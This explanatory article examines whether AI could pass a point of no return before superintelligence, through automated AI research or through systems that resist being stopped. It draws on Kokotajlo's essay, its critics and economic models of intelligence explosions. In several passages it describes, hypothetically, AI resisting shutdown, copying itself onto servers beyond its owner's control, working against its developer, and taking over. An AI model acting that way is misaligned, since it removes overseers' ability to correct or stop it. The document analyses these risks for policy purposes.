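# Points of no return below superintelligence: automated AI research and systems that resist being stopped

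## What is meant by a point of no return below superintelligence?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems, writing software or planning a military campaign. As of late 2026, nobody has built it. Many of the leading AI companies say they plan to build it, while a range of scientists, politicians and religious leaders want governments to ban it, at least for now.

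A narrower dispute within that one is over whether a ban on superintelligence would come too late. Some people who fear superintelligence think it would, because AI could reach a stage well short of superintelligence after which nobody could stop further development. They would set the limit earlier, at the point where AI systems can do AI research themselves or people can no longer reliably switch them off. Others doubt that such a stage exists, or that anyone could recognise it beforehand.

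### What a ban on superintelligence would forbid

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence released in late 2025. Its signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public firmly supports it. The statement had over 50,000 signatories around its launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and 71,390 by July 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security advisor Susan Rice among the first signatories. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the statement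 as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it could kill everyone, and not a ban "in the usual sense".

Both conditions would take a long time to meet, presumably by design. The Statement is vaguer about where the prohibition begins. The Future of Life Institute's website describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release uses "most". A system could meet the "most" definition well before the "essentially all" one. Neither definition makes clear when a company has started to *develop* superintelligence rather than a somewhat better model than last year's.

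### The last moment to act

"Point of no return" is a term from flying. *Annex 6* (2022), which contains the rules for operating aircraft set by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, defines it as the last place on a route from which the crew can still choose between flying on to the destination and diverting to an available alternate airport along the way.

On 7 October 2013 a Boeing 757 of the Royal New Zealand Air Force left Christchurch for an ice runway in Antarctica with 117 passengers. *Past the Point of Safe Return* (Lacagnina, 2015) retells the official investigators' findings. Three hours into a flight of nearly five, the crew reached the point after which they would not have enough fuel to return to Christchurch or to reach any other airfield in Antarctica that could take a 757. Observers had mentioned a fog bank about 5 km from the runway but did not expect it to matter, and the forecast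 was good, so the crew flew on. About 20 minutes later they heard that the weather at the airfield was getting worse. They broke off one approach, circled for nearly two hours, and broke off another. On the third attempt they descended below the published minimum height and landed in a near-whiteout, with no injuries.

The crew of that flight decided to continue hours before the dangerous part, when they had a sound aircraft and a favourable forecast. By the time they had cause for alarm, they could no longer turn back. The investigators concluded that the reported weather had met the criteria for continuing, so nobody had broken a rule.

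For AI, too, the point of no return is the time after which people can no longer do much to avert a bad outcome, even if the outcome comes later. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo applies this distinction to machines seizing power, and says the point of no return could come years before the seizure.

The flight also shows the difference between leading and lagging indicators, which matters for anticipating a point of no return. The fog bank was a leading indicator because it appeared before the crew passed that point. The report of fog over the runway was accurate, but it was a lagging indicator, which came too late for the crew to turn round.

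The comparison has limits. After passing the point, the passengers could still survive, but their survival depended on skill and luck. More importantly, a flight crew can calculate where the point lies because they know the distance and how fast the engines burn fuel. There is no agreed way to make a similar calculation for AI, which causes much of the disagreement about an earlier line.

### The argument for an earlier line

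The case for placing the limit below superintelligence goes like this:

1. A ban does nothing by itself. Someone has to detect that a developer is nearing the limit, someone has to decide what to do, and then the activity has to stop. The time that all this takes is the response time.
2. If the limit stands at superintelligence, the whole response has to fit between the first convincing sign that superintelligence is close and the day it arrives.
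3. AI that falls short of superintelligence may already be good enough at AI research to shorten that interval drastically.
4. AI that falls short of superintelligence may also be able to keep people from shutting it down. An order to stop would then have no reliable effect, however early it came.
5. Either ability could therefore defeat the ban while every developer was still obeying it to the letter.
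6. So the limit should stand lower, at whichever of the two abilities comes first. It should also stand some way below that ability, because detection and decision take time there too. That extra distance, between the level at which development stops and the level that people think dangerous, is the margin, or buffer.

Few people would dispute that bans take time to work. The argument depends much more on the two "may"s and on the assumption that one of these abilities arrives well before superintelligence. If the first AI able to do all of AI research were also superhuman at nearly everything else, the earlier point of no return would coincide with superintelligence.

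How suddenly the abilities arrive also matters. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks runaway self-improvement is possible but gradual improvement is more likely, with AI becoming a little more useful to AI research at each stage. People might then be able to intervene before systems become dangerously capable. On that view, the interval in the second step stays long enough, and a limit at superintelligence might hold.

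Another reply is that the argument misreads the ban. The signatories want to prohibit the *development* of superintelligence, which may already cover the research leading up to it. But an inspector would then need to know which research counts, and specifying that amounts to drawing the earlier line.

Finally, a lower limit would give up more of AI's benefits. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. It still values the goal because, as Mint quotes the company, an "automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". ("Alignment" is the work of making AI systems act as people intend.) A rule that stopped AI from doing AI research could also stop it from doing safety and alignment research. Someone who accepts every other step of the argument might still reject its conclusion for this reason.

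Such a limit can be a capability threshold or a red line. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator promises to act, for instance by adding security or holding back a release. A red line is a stricter limit that nobody may cross, or that must trigger a strong response if crossed.

### The two candidates

The first candidate is automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of developing better AI. The idea is older than the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine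 could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. He was hopeful about such a machine and wrote that "the survival of man" depended on building one early.

Good's ultraintelligent machine is roughly what people now call superintelligence, so in the 1965 version the explosion starts at superintelligence, and a ban placed there would come in time. But the reasoning relies only on the machine's ability to design machines. A system that was mediocre at poetry and diplomacy but excellent at AI research would set off the same explosion. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had asked only for a machine that was "good enough" to work on the design of a better one. The modern argument for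 drawing the line before superintelligence is closer to the 1959 wording.

The chain is now called recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then improve the next ones. "Intelligence explosion" now refers to the possible result, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether a fully automated loop would accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. The loop speeds up if *r* is above 1, holds steady if it is 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers in which 53% gave an intelligence explosion at least even odds and the rest thought it less likely.

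The second candidate is resistance to being stopped, meaning an AI system's ability to keep running, or to keep pursuing its task, when the people responsible for it want it to stop. Alan Turing said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good's 1965 paper also raised the problem, but quotations often cut its famous sentence short. In the fuller version that Gizmodo printed, the machine is the last necessary invention provided that it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

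The candidates would undermine a ban in different ways. Automated research would shorten the time available to impose one. If a company's systems did all of its research and obeyed every instruction, a government could order the company to stop and the order would work, but the government might have weeks to issue it instead of the years it had counted on. Systems that resist being stopped would take away the means of enforcing a ban. If a system no better at AI research than an ordinary engineer had copied itself onto servers that its owner does not control, there would be plenty of time to act against it but no dependable way to do so.

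The two points also differ in whether developers want to reach them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a limit at that point would forbid something that companies are spending heavily to get. No developer advertises a system that it cannot switch off. If a system becomes able to resist being stopped, that will probably be an unwelcome by-product, so a rule against it has to deal with accidents and concealment more than with deliberate attempts. This ability is also harder to attribute to the system alone, because whether people can stop a model also depends on how well the company guards its servers, watches its logs and rehearses a shutdown. The same model might be stoppable in one company and not in another.

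Automated AI research could lead to systems that resist being stopped. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that if AI systems design their own successors, those successors may become harder for people to understand and therefore to oversee.

### Stages of automation

Automated AI research comes in degrees. At the lowest, a human researcher chooses the question, designs the experiment and judges the result, and the AI assists by writing code or finding errors. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint that developers have worked this way for years, using one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

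At the middle stage the AI is an agent working under human direction. A person chooses the goal and judges the result, while the AI breaks the goal into steps, runs the experiments and reports back. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. In the same month OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These are the companies' own descriptions of their products.

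The last stage is full automation, in which AI systems choose the research questions, do the work and produce their successor with no human taking part. This is a bigger step up from directed agents than it may look, because if people still have to do even a tenth of the work, and the rest has to wait for them, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, however fast the machines are. Full automation removes that limit, though the supply of computing power may impose another.

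Companies disagree about which of these stages counts as recursive self-improvement. Mint reports that some use the term for any contribution by AI to improving AI models, while others reserve it for AI that does so fully autonomously. A claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" can therefore be true under the first definition but not the second.

Outsiders see little of this directly because it depends on internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of an AI system, often before public release. In late 2026 the best outside view came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled within a year. It also found that humans remained in control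 and used the models largely as research assistants, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), one of METR's conclusions was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

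## Is there one identifiable point, or a gradual loss of options?

In October 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo posted an essay about the point of no return on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI. It offered advice to those who expected powerful AI soon and were asking whether career plans that take many years to produce results still made sense. The usual answer was that a plan had to produce results before AI took over, meaning before AI systems held political control, ordered people about and had a monopoly on violence. Kokotajlo thought this deadline was too late. He wrote that the date that matters is the day when people working on AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it.

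Kokotajlo thought the point of no return might come years before the milestones that forecasters usually watch, such as world economic output doubling within four years or the deployment of a superhuman general AI. Those milestones measure AI's past effects on the world. People's ability to change course depends on other things, such as what rival developers are doing and whether governments will listen, and these can go wrong while AI is still fairly weak. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about climate change, where effects lag so far behind causes that the time to act ends long before the damage arrives.

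### Three ways to run out of options

Kokotajlo supports the claim with three short scenarios. In one, a developer has a superhuman AI agent and keeps it isolated because nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own, and there is not enough time to convince them of the danger. Once they release their systems, only the isolated one could oppose them, and it is just as untrustworthy. Kokotajlo says "it's already game over" at that point, even though conquering the world might still take years.

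In another scenario, there is no superhuman system. Weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and are starting to speed up growth. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. They also make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow the work down or keep AIs out of positions of power. People then wish they had built a political movement earlier, when they had fewer opponents.

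The remaining scenario requires even less AI capability. In it, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, and ideological factions with plenty of money and data have the best persuasion tools. Politics becomes so tribal that no government or AI company can attend to a new and complicated risk. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people who worry about AI breaks up or becomes worse at working out what is true.

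The persuasion scenario is the easiest to doubt. Radio and television also changed propaganda, and societies have become worse at handling new problems and then recovered. Bad public debate would be a point of no return only if it lasted until dangerous AI arrived.

The scenarios support only part of the case for setting a limit below superintelligence. The isolated agent is already superhuman, so an effective ban on superintelligence would prevent that scenario. In the other two, the point of no return comes well below superintelligence, but AI does not take over AI research or resist being switched off, so a limit at those two abilities would not prevent them.

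Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, evidently does not think the point has passed, since he has been promoting a policy plan to delay superintelligence. He discusses the plan in an interview listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

### How much can people still change?

The word "significantly" does a lot of work in Kokotajlo's definition. One way to make it precise is to compare two chances at each date *t*. Let *B(t)* be the chance of a good outcome if people take the best action still available to them at that date, and *N(t)* the chance if they do nothing. Their influence is the difference:

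*I(t) = B(t) − N(t)*

The point of no return is then the date after which *I(t)* stays below some small number.

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. A government is deciding whether to restrict its AI industry. If nobody ever acts, the chance of a good outcome is 30%, and in the futures that go badly, AI takes control in year 10. The longer the government waits, the less its best action achieves. A small campaign group can also act but has much less power. All the chances are estimated in year 0.

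| Year | Good outcome if the government acts | Good outcome if nobody acts | Government's influence | Campaign group's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 12 points |
| 2 | 62% | 30% | 32 points | 8 points |
| 4 | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 4 points |
| 6 | 38% | 30% | 8 points | 1 point |
| 8 | 33% | 30% | 3 points | 0 points |

The government passes its point of no return between years 4 and 6 if "small" means less than 10 points, and between years 6 and 8 if it means less than 5. The campaign group drops below 10 points before year 2. So the same world has several points of no return, depending on the actor and on what counts as small. All of them come before the takeover, as Kokotajlo said they would.

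The chance in the third column stays at 30% because doing nothing until year 4 and nothing afterward is the same as never acting. In reality, the estimates would change as people learned more. Influence could even rise for a time, for instance if researchers found a reliable way to align AI in year 3, so the definition requires influence to *stay* low.

A small difference can mean that people have little influence because the problem is nearly solved, as when the chance of a good outcome is 95% without action and 96% with it. A point of no return in the sense that worries Kokotajlo therefore also requires *N(t)* to be low.

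"Available" is harder to define. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, somebody could in principle always type out the source code of a safe superintelligence. If that counts as an available action, there is never a point of no return. The definition works only if it is restricted to actions that people might realistically think of and carry out, and people will disagree about which actions those are.

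### The continuum objection

The writer Zack M. Davis made the best-known criticism of the essay in comments for LessWrong's yearly review of old posts. He agreed that the time to prevent something is before it happens. But he thought the point of no return depends on somebody's plans and means, and that the essay wrongly treated it as a fact about the world.

He gave the example of a 1 kg ball falling towards the ground. When it becomes too late to catch the ball depends on how strong the net is. Without air resistance, the ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second. A net that can absorb 19.6 kg·m/s will stop it during the first two seconds of its fall, and a net twice as strong will stop it during the first four. The moment of no return therefore can't be used to decide which net to buy, because calculating it requires knowing the net's strength.

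Davis went further, arguing that influence over something as complicated as the development of AI probably declines along a continuum, with no event that anyone could usefully call the end of it. In his view, a pessimist should think that most of the loss has already happened, some of it when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, did not set aside his other work to focus on alignment.

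Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. He noted that he had defined the point relative to a "we", a group of people whose influence could shrink. He also said that he measures the loss against the influence people have *now*, so what they failed to do in 1960 does not count. He offered to describe the single date as a "clarifying toy model". Davis acknowledged that the essay ends by allowing that control might slip away over several years, or might already have begun to, but he still thought this gradual loss was the underlying reality and the essay treated it as an afterthought.

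Davis is right about the date, as the invented table shows. But a continuous decline can still be fast, leaving little time to respond. The argument for an earlier line depends on influence falling steeply somewhere below superintelligence. That might happen because automated research uses up the time for a response, or because systems that resist being stopped take away the means. In either case, most of the government's 40 points could go within a few months, and it would matter little which week anyone called the point of no return. If influence instead falls by a few points a year throughout, neither ability is an especially good place to set a limit.

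### Losing influence without crossing anything

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a sudden drop. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People also have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, the need for people shrinks and the explicit controls weaken with it. Losses in one area add to losses in the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture. They think the loss of control could be effectively irreversible.

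In such a future, no AI system has to resist an order or design its successor, and each replacement might be something that an employer, a customer or a ministry wanted. A government could therefore enforce the earlier line's limits on both abilities perfectly, and its citizens could still lose their influence.

The account is an argument about incentives, and no measured decline supports it. It also depends on AI replacing people across most of the economy. If people are still needed for much of the work, they keep their bargaining power. AI that makes them unnecessary might have to be close to superintelligence anyway. The replacement might also be slow enough for people to notice and change the rules.

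The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's impact to be slow, and they find this reassuring. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, whose effects could still be large. They reject the utopian and dystopian habit of treating AI as "akin to a separate species", as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard. According to a course page at Aalborg University, they forecast that the impacts will unfold over decades and hold that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control. Electricity shows how this could work. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, which gave people time to write safety codes and train inspectors.

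On this view, there is no single danger point that a limit could be set just below. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, carries a post whose subtitle denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical review of their work by oliviahelens, reports that they want policy to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. In the table's terms, restricting the industry might lower the chance of a good outcome.

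The same reviewer thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market will change. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* also makes a good objection to their reasoning: impacts may arrive gradually *at first* even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Electricity, for example, never helped people invent better kinds of electricity faster and faster. Automated AI research could also take place entirely inside one company, which would not have to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger for what comes afterwards, because even a system invented in a week might meet the usual delays in affecting the outside world, unless it could get round them.

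People can disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor without wanting to draw the line earlier. The reviewer believes that AI is not a normal technology and opposes slowing down for that reason, because adversaries would keep improving their offensive abilities while the West's defences did not advance.

### Could the line simply be a convention?

Someone who accepts Davis's objection can still want a limit, because laws often set exact limits on things that change gradually. Many countries let people vote from their eighteenth birthday, although their judgement is no different from the day before. Speed limits work the same way, since driving at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50. A law that let people vote once they were "sufficiently mature" would be much closer to what legislators care about, but it would be a much worse law, because officials at every polling station would have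 to argue about who qualified.

A rule against automated AI research does not need a natural boundary. It could cap the share of research that AI may do unsupervised, even if research looks much the same just before and just after the cap is crossed. If someone could measure that share, developers would know what they may not build, inspectors would know what to look for, and governments could agree on what counts as a violation.

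Even without a sharp edge, some places to draw the line are better than others. In the invented table, reasonable people could disagree about whether to set the limit at AI's abilities in year 2 or year 4, but anyone who takes the numbers seriously would consider year 8 a mistake.

The convention cannot show that a particular line is the right one. Road authorities have decades of crash records showing how the risk of death rises with speed, and if too many pedestrians die under a limit of 50 km/h, the authority can lower it to 30. Nobody has similar records for automated AI research, and if the line turned out to be too high, there might be no chance to lower it. People would also lose benefits under a line that was too low, without ever learning that the restriction had been unnecessary.

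Countries can also have different traffic or voting rules, because each mostly suffers the effects of its own mistakes. With AI, one country's lax limit could make everyone else's ineffective. Governments would therefore have to agree on a common limit, and "we had to put it somewhere" is a weak argument to use on a government that wants it a little higher. A developer just below the limit will make the same objection and have a lot of money to support it.

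### Why people might notice only afterwards

*B(t)* is the chance of a good outcome under the best action available. If nobody takes that action, nobody observes what it would have achieved. After a catastrophe, people could say that the point of no return had passed, but not exactly when. For example, historians would disagree about whether a treaty two years earlier would have worked.

The decisive moment might also look unimportant. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, includes an AI called Agent-4 that is suspected of working against its developer. According to one LessWrong commenter, the point of no return in the version that ends badly is the decision to declare Agent-4 innocent. Someone present might realise what was at stake in that decision. But the commenter says that if Agent-4 had never come under suspicion, the point would have come earlier, with decisions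 such as allocating too little computing power to alignment checks, which the company would have recorded as an ordinary budget item.

Even people who share the same fears cannot agree on which options have closed, according to a comment on the LessWrong essay *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*. The essay argues that a single G20 country could once have made it a priority to ban superintelligence and the work leading up to it, but that this is no longer conceivable. Another commenter could easily imagine a country doing so. China's leader might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and demand international negotiations, or voters who had lost their jobs to AI might elect a government hostile to it. The commenter conceded that the next election might come too late.

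Announcing that the option has closed while it is still open could do harm, because people who think they have passed the point of no return have little reason to keep trying.

### Able to stop, but unwilling

*AI Timelines and Points of No Return* also names the problem in Kokotajlo's scenario of weak AIs spreading through the economy. It calls this a "Soft" point of no return, when AI systems "can" in theory be turned off but there is not enough geopolitical will left to do it. It describes this as about as hard to reverse as the "Hard" kind, and quite likely to come first.

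Dependence on AI could destroy the will to stop it. Companies that earn a lot from AI can pay for lobbyists and campaigns, and governments come to rely on the tax. It could also happen without bad motives. A hospital might use AI for its rota, its drug orders and its first reading of scans, and over ten years stop training people to do this work. A minister who ordered a shutdown would then be putting patients at risk that week to avoid a danger that experts still dispute. Refusing could be sensible each time the question came up, and a shutdown would be more disruptive the next time.

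One commenter cites a small real example, GPT-4o, which OpenAI discontinued when it released GPT-5 and then brought back for paying users because the public liked it. This is weak evidence about governments, because a company was deciding which products to sell, nobody was claiming that GPT-4o endangered the world, and OpenAI could still switch it off. But it shows that users' attachment alone can make a developer reverse a shutdown, even when a newer model is available.

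Another commenter objected that a lack of political will is not a point of *no return*, because there may be some next year even if there is none today. The essay's author replied that he had put it badly. He meant a condition in which so much has been captured that no independent will to govern remains, not merely a year in which nobody wants to regulate AI.

That condition is much more extreme, and history gives some reason to doubt that dependence usually leads to it. By the 1980s the world relied on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, for refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Governments still agreed in 1987 to cut back on CFCs and later phased most of them out. They had substitutes, though, so refrigeration continued. For AI, the nearest equivalent to those substitutes would be older, weaker systems and people who still know how to do the work themselves. If those disappear,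 stopping becomes much harder.

Whether unwillingness to shut systems down counts as a point of no return depends on the earlier question of which actions are "available". If shutting down is available whenever someone could physically do it, human influence stays high until systems can resist. If it is available only when people might choose it, they could lose their influence while still physically able to shut the systems down.

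A gradual loss of options is the more useful reading for planning, but it means that the objection to a limit at superintelligence also applies to earlier limits. A limit at automated research or at resistance could also come too late if people had already become unwilling to enforce it. Preventing that would take a different kind of rule, such as a government requirement that hospitals and banks show once a year that they can run for a week without AI.

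## How could automated AI research outrun a limit set at superintelligence?

A ban on superintelligence needs time to work, and automated AI research could use up that time. How quickly it would do so depends on how fast AI systems could improve without people doing the research, and on what would slow them down. Economists and AI researchers have estimated both, mostly from limited data.

### How the loop works

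Suppose a company has an AI system that can do all the work of its human researchers about as well as they can. The company runs many copies of the system to look for better software, such as a training method that gets the same result with half the computing power, or code that lets the same chips run twice as many copies. It uses what they find to build a successor, which takes over the research. Because the successor is more efficient or more capable, the company now has a larger or better research staff on the same computers.

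The successor can start work almost as soon as it exists, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on what software could do with a fixed stock of chips. Its co-authors include Bengio and Hinton, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate research.

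Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run an automated staff equivalent to 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands of people. To get this figure, they divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI could generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that an AI model produces on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's systems and that no chips are used to serve paying customers.

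### When does the loop speed up?

Twenty million researchers would not necessarily make progress faster and faster, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Economists describe the contest between more researchers and harder problems with a simple model. Once research is fully automated, and if the stock of chips stays fixed, the growth rate of software is

*growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)*

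*S* is the level of software. It doubles when, for example, the same chips can run twice as many equally good researchers. The constant *c* sets the starting speed. λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress goes when research effort rises. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is 1, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *S* appears with both λ and β because, in a fully automated loop, better software amounts to more research effort but also means that more of the easy ideas are gone.

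The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β. They say how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of software takes six months, the model gives these times:

| Doubling of software | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.8 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Third | 3.8 months | 6 months | 11 months |
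| Fourth | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| All four | about 18 months | 24 months | about 40 months |

At *r* = 1.5, β is two thirds and λ − β is one third, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, and the next doubling takes about a fifth less time. At *r* = 0.7, β is 1.43 and the growth rate falls by about a quarter with each doubling.

In the model, if *r* stayed at 1.5 forever, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 29 months. No program can become infinitely efficient, and Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as progress meets computational and physical limits. The number of doublings before then matters for a ban, but the model cannot be used to predict it.

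### Estimating r

The idea that *r* might exceed 1 for AI software comes in large part from Forethought, which argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with the rate of software improvement in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields start at 0.7 and 0.4, values at which the loop would fizzle out.

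Ho and Whitfill acknowledge several weaknesses. Counting language papers misses ideas that language researchers borrowed from computer vision. The economic model behind *r* describes inputs that grow by a few percent a year, while automated research could multiply them by thousands. The model also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which implies that an infinite number would make infinite progress immediately, when in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

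The paper also estimates *r* with a different measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's spending and staff after late 2022. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, computing power grew somewhat faster, and staff grew more slowly. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, *r* is about 0.96. Both measures are reasonable, but they put *r* on opposite sides of the line between speeding up and slowing down.

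Chan and colleagues use the average of the paper-based estimates, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. They start from today's pace, at which software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, with a year's worth at today's pace taking about five weeks. The 17 months start only once research is fully automated, and the result requires *r* to hold and no other bottleneck to appear.

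### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues discuss four things that could hold back the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time no matter how clever the researchers are.

The estimates of *r* already allow for diminishing returns, at least as human researchers have experienced them. AI research has used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Today's AI agents, though, seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while spending on human labour kept producing gains. The agents' results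 come from a single run.

The dispute over compute is mainly about experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and if chips are scarce, a million automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting to use them. Optimists expect them to manage with fewer, smaller and better-designed experiments. Sceptics reply that an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so experiments have to grow with the most advanced models.

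Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether compute and labour can replace each other in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two can replace each other. The measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can largely stand in for the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which would make a shortage of compute less likely to stall the loop of AI improving AI.

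Whitfill and Wu then assumed that useful experiments must be as large as the latest models, or a fixed fraction of that size. Such experiments became more expensive over the decade, and the estimate dropped to about zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and in that case Whitfill and Wu think a software-only explosion is implausible. Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, one per company per year, and the data cannot show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that share changed.

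Some evidence supports the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found better algorithms cut training compute by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. But companies expected their models to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods suited to large ones. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for different methods and might find them.

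Compute could also slow the loop without stopping it. Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which extra researchers always help somewhat, but compute accounts for two thirds of the result. That divides every estimate of *r* by three, which puts them all below 1. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses another standard formula, in which an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. A year of progress would then take 12 days, so the loop could be very fast even with that limit.

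Data may also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get round this by letting models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. Computers can also check most AI research, but often not biology, where someone has to grow cells to test a result.

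*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate for tasks that are hard to automate. It separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own returns, and both must exceed 1 for a runaway loop.

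Tadepalli puts the returns for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and for efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. The capability estimate relies on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that AI systems complete half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. Turning that into a share of all research tasks takes strong assumptions, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Still, it suggests that slow gains in efficiency are more likely to be the obstacle than the remaining human tasks. Published estimates for efficiency differ tenfold. In this model, AI never does all of the research, so an explosion could begin while people were still doing some of it, and a rule that waited for full automation might be too late.

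The remaining constraint is the time it takes to train new models. Large training runs can take three months or more, and in the example with *r* = 1.5, every doubling after the fourth would take less time than that. Developers can improve an existing model further without training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training shortens the runs. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much either method would help.

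### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's loop could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves for a given increase in research effort, how much model capability rises when software improves, and how much research effort rises when capability does. If the product exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

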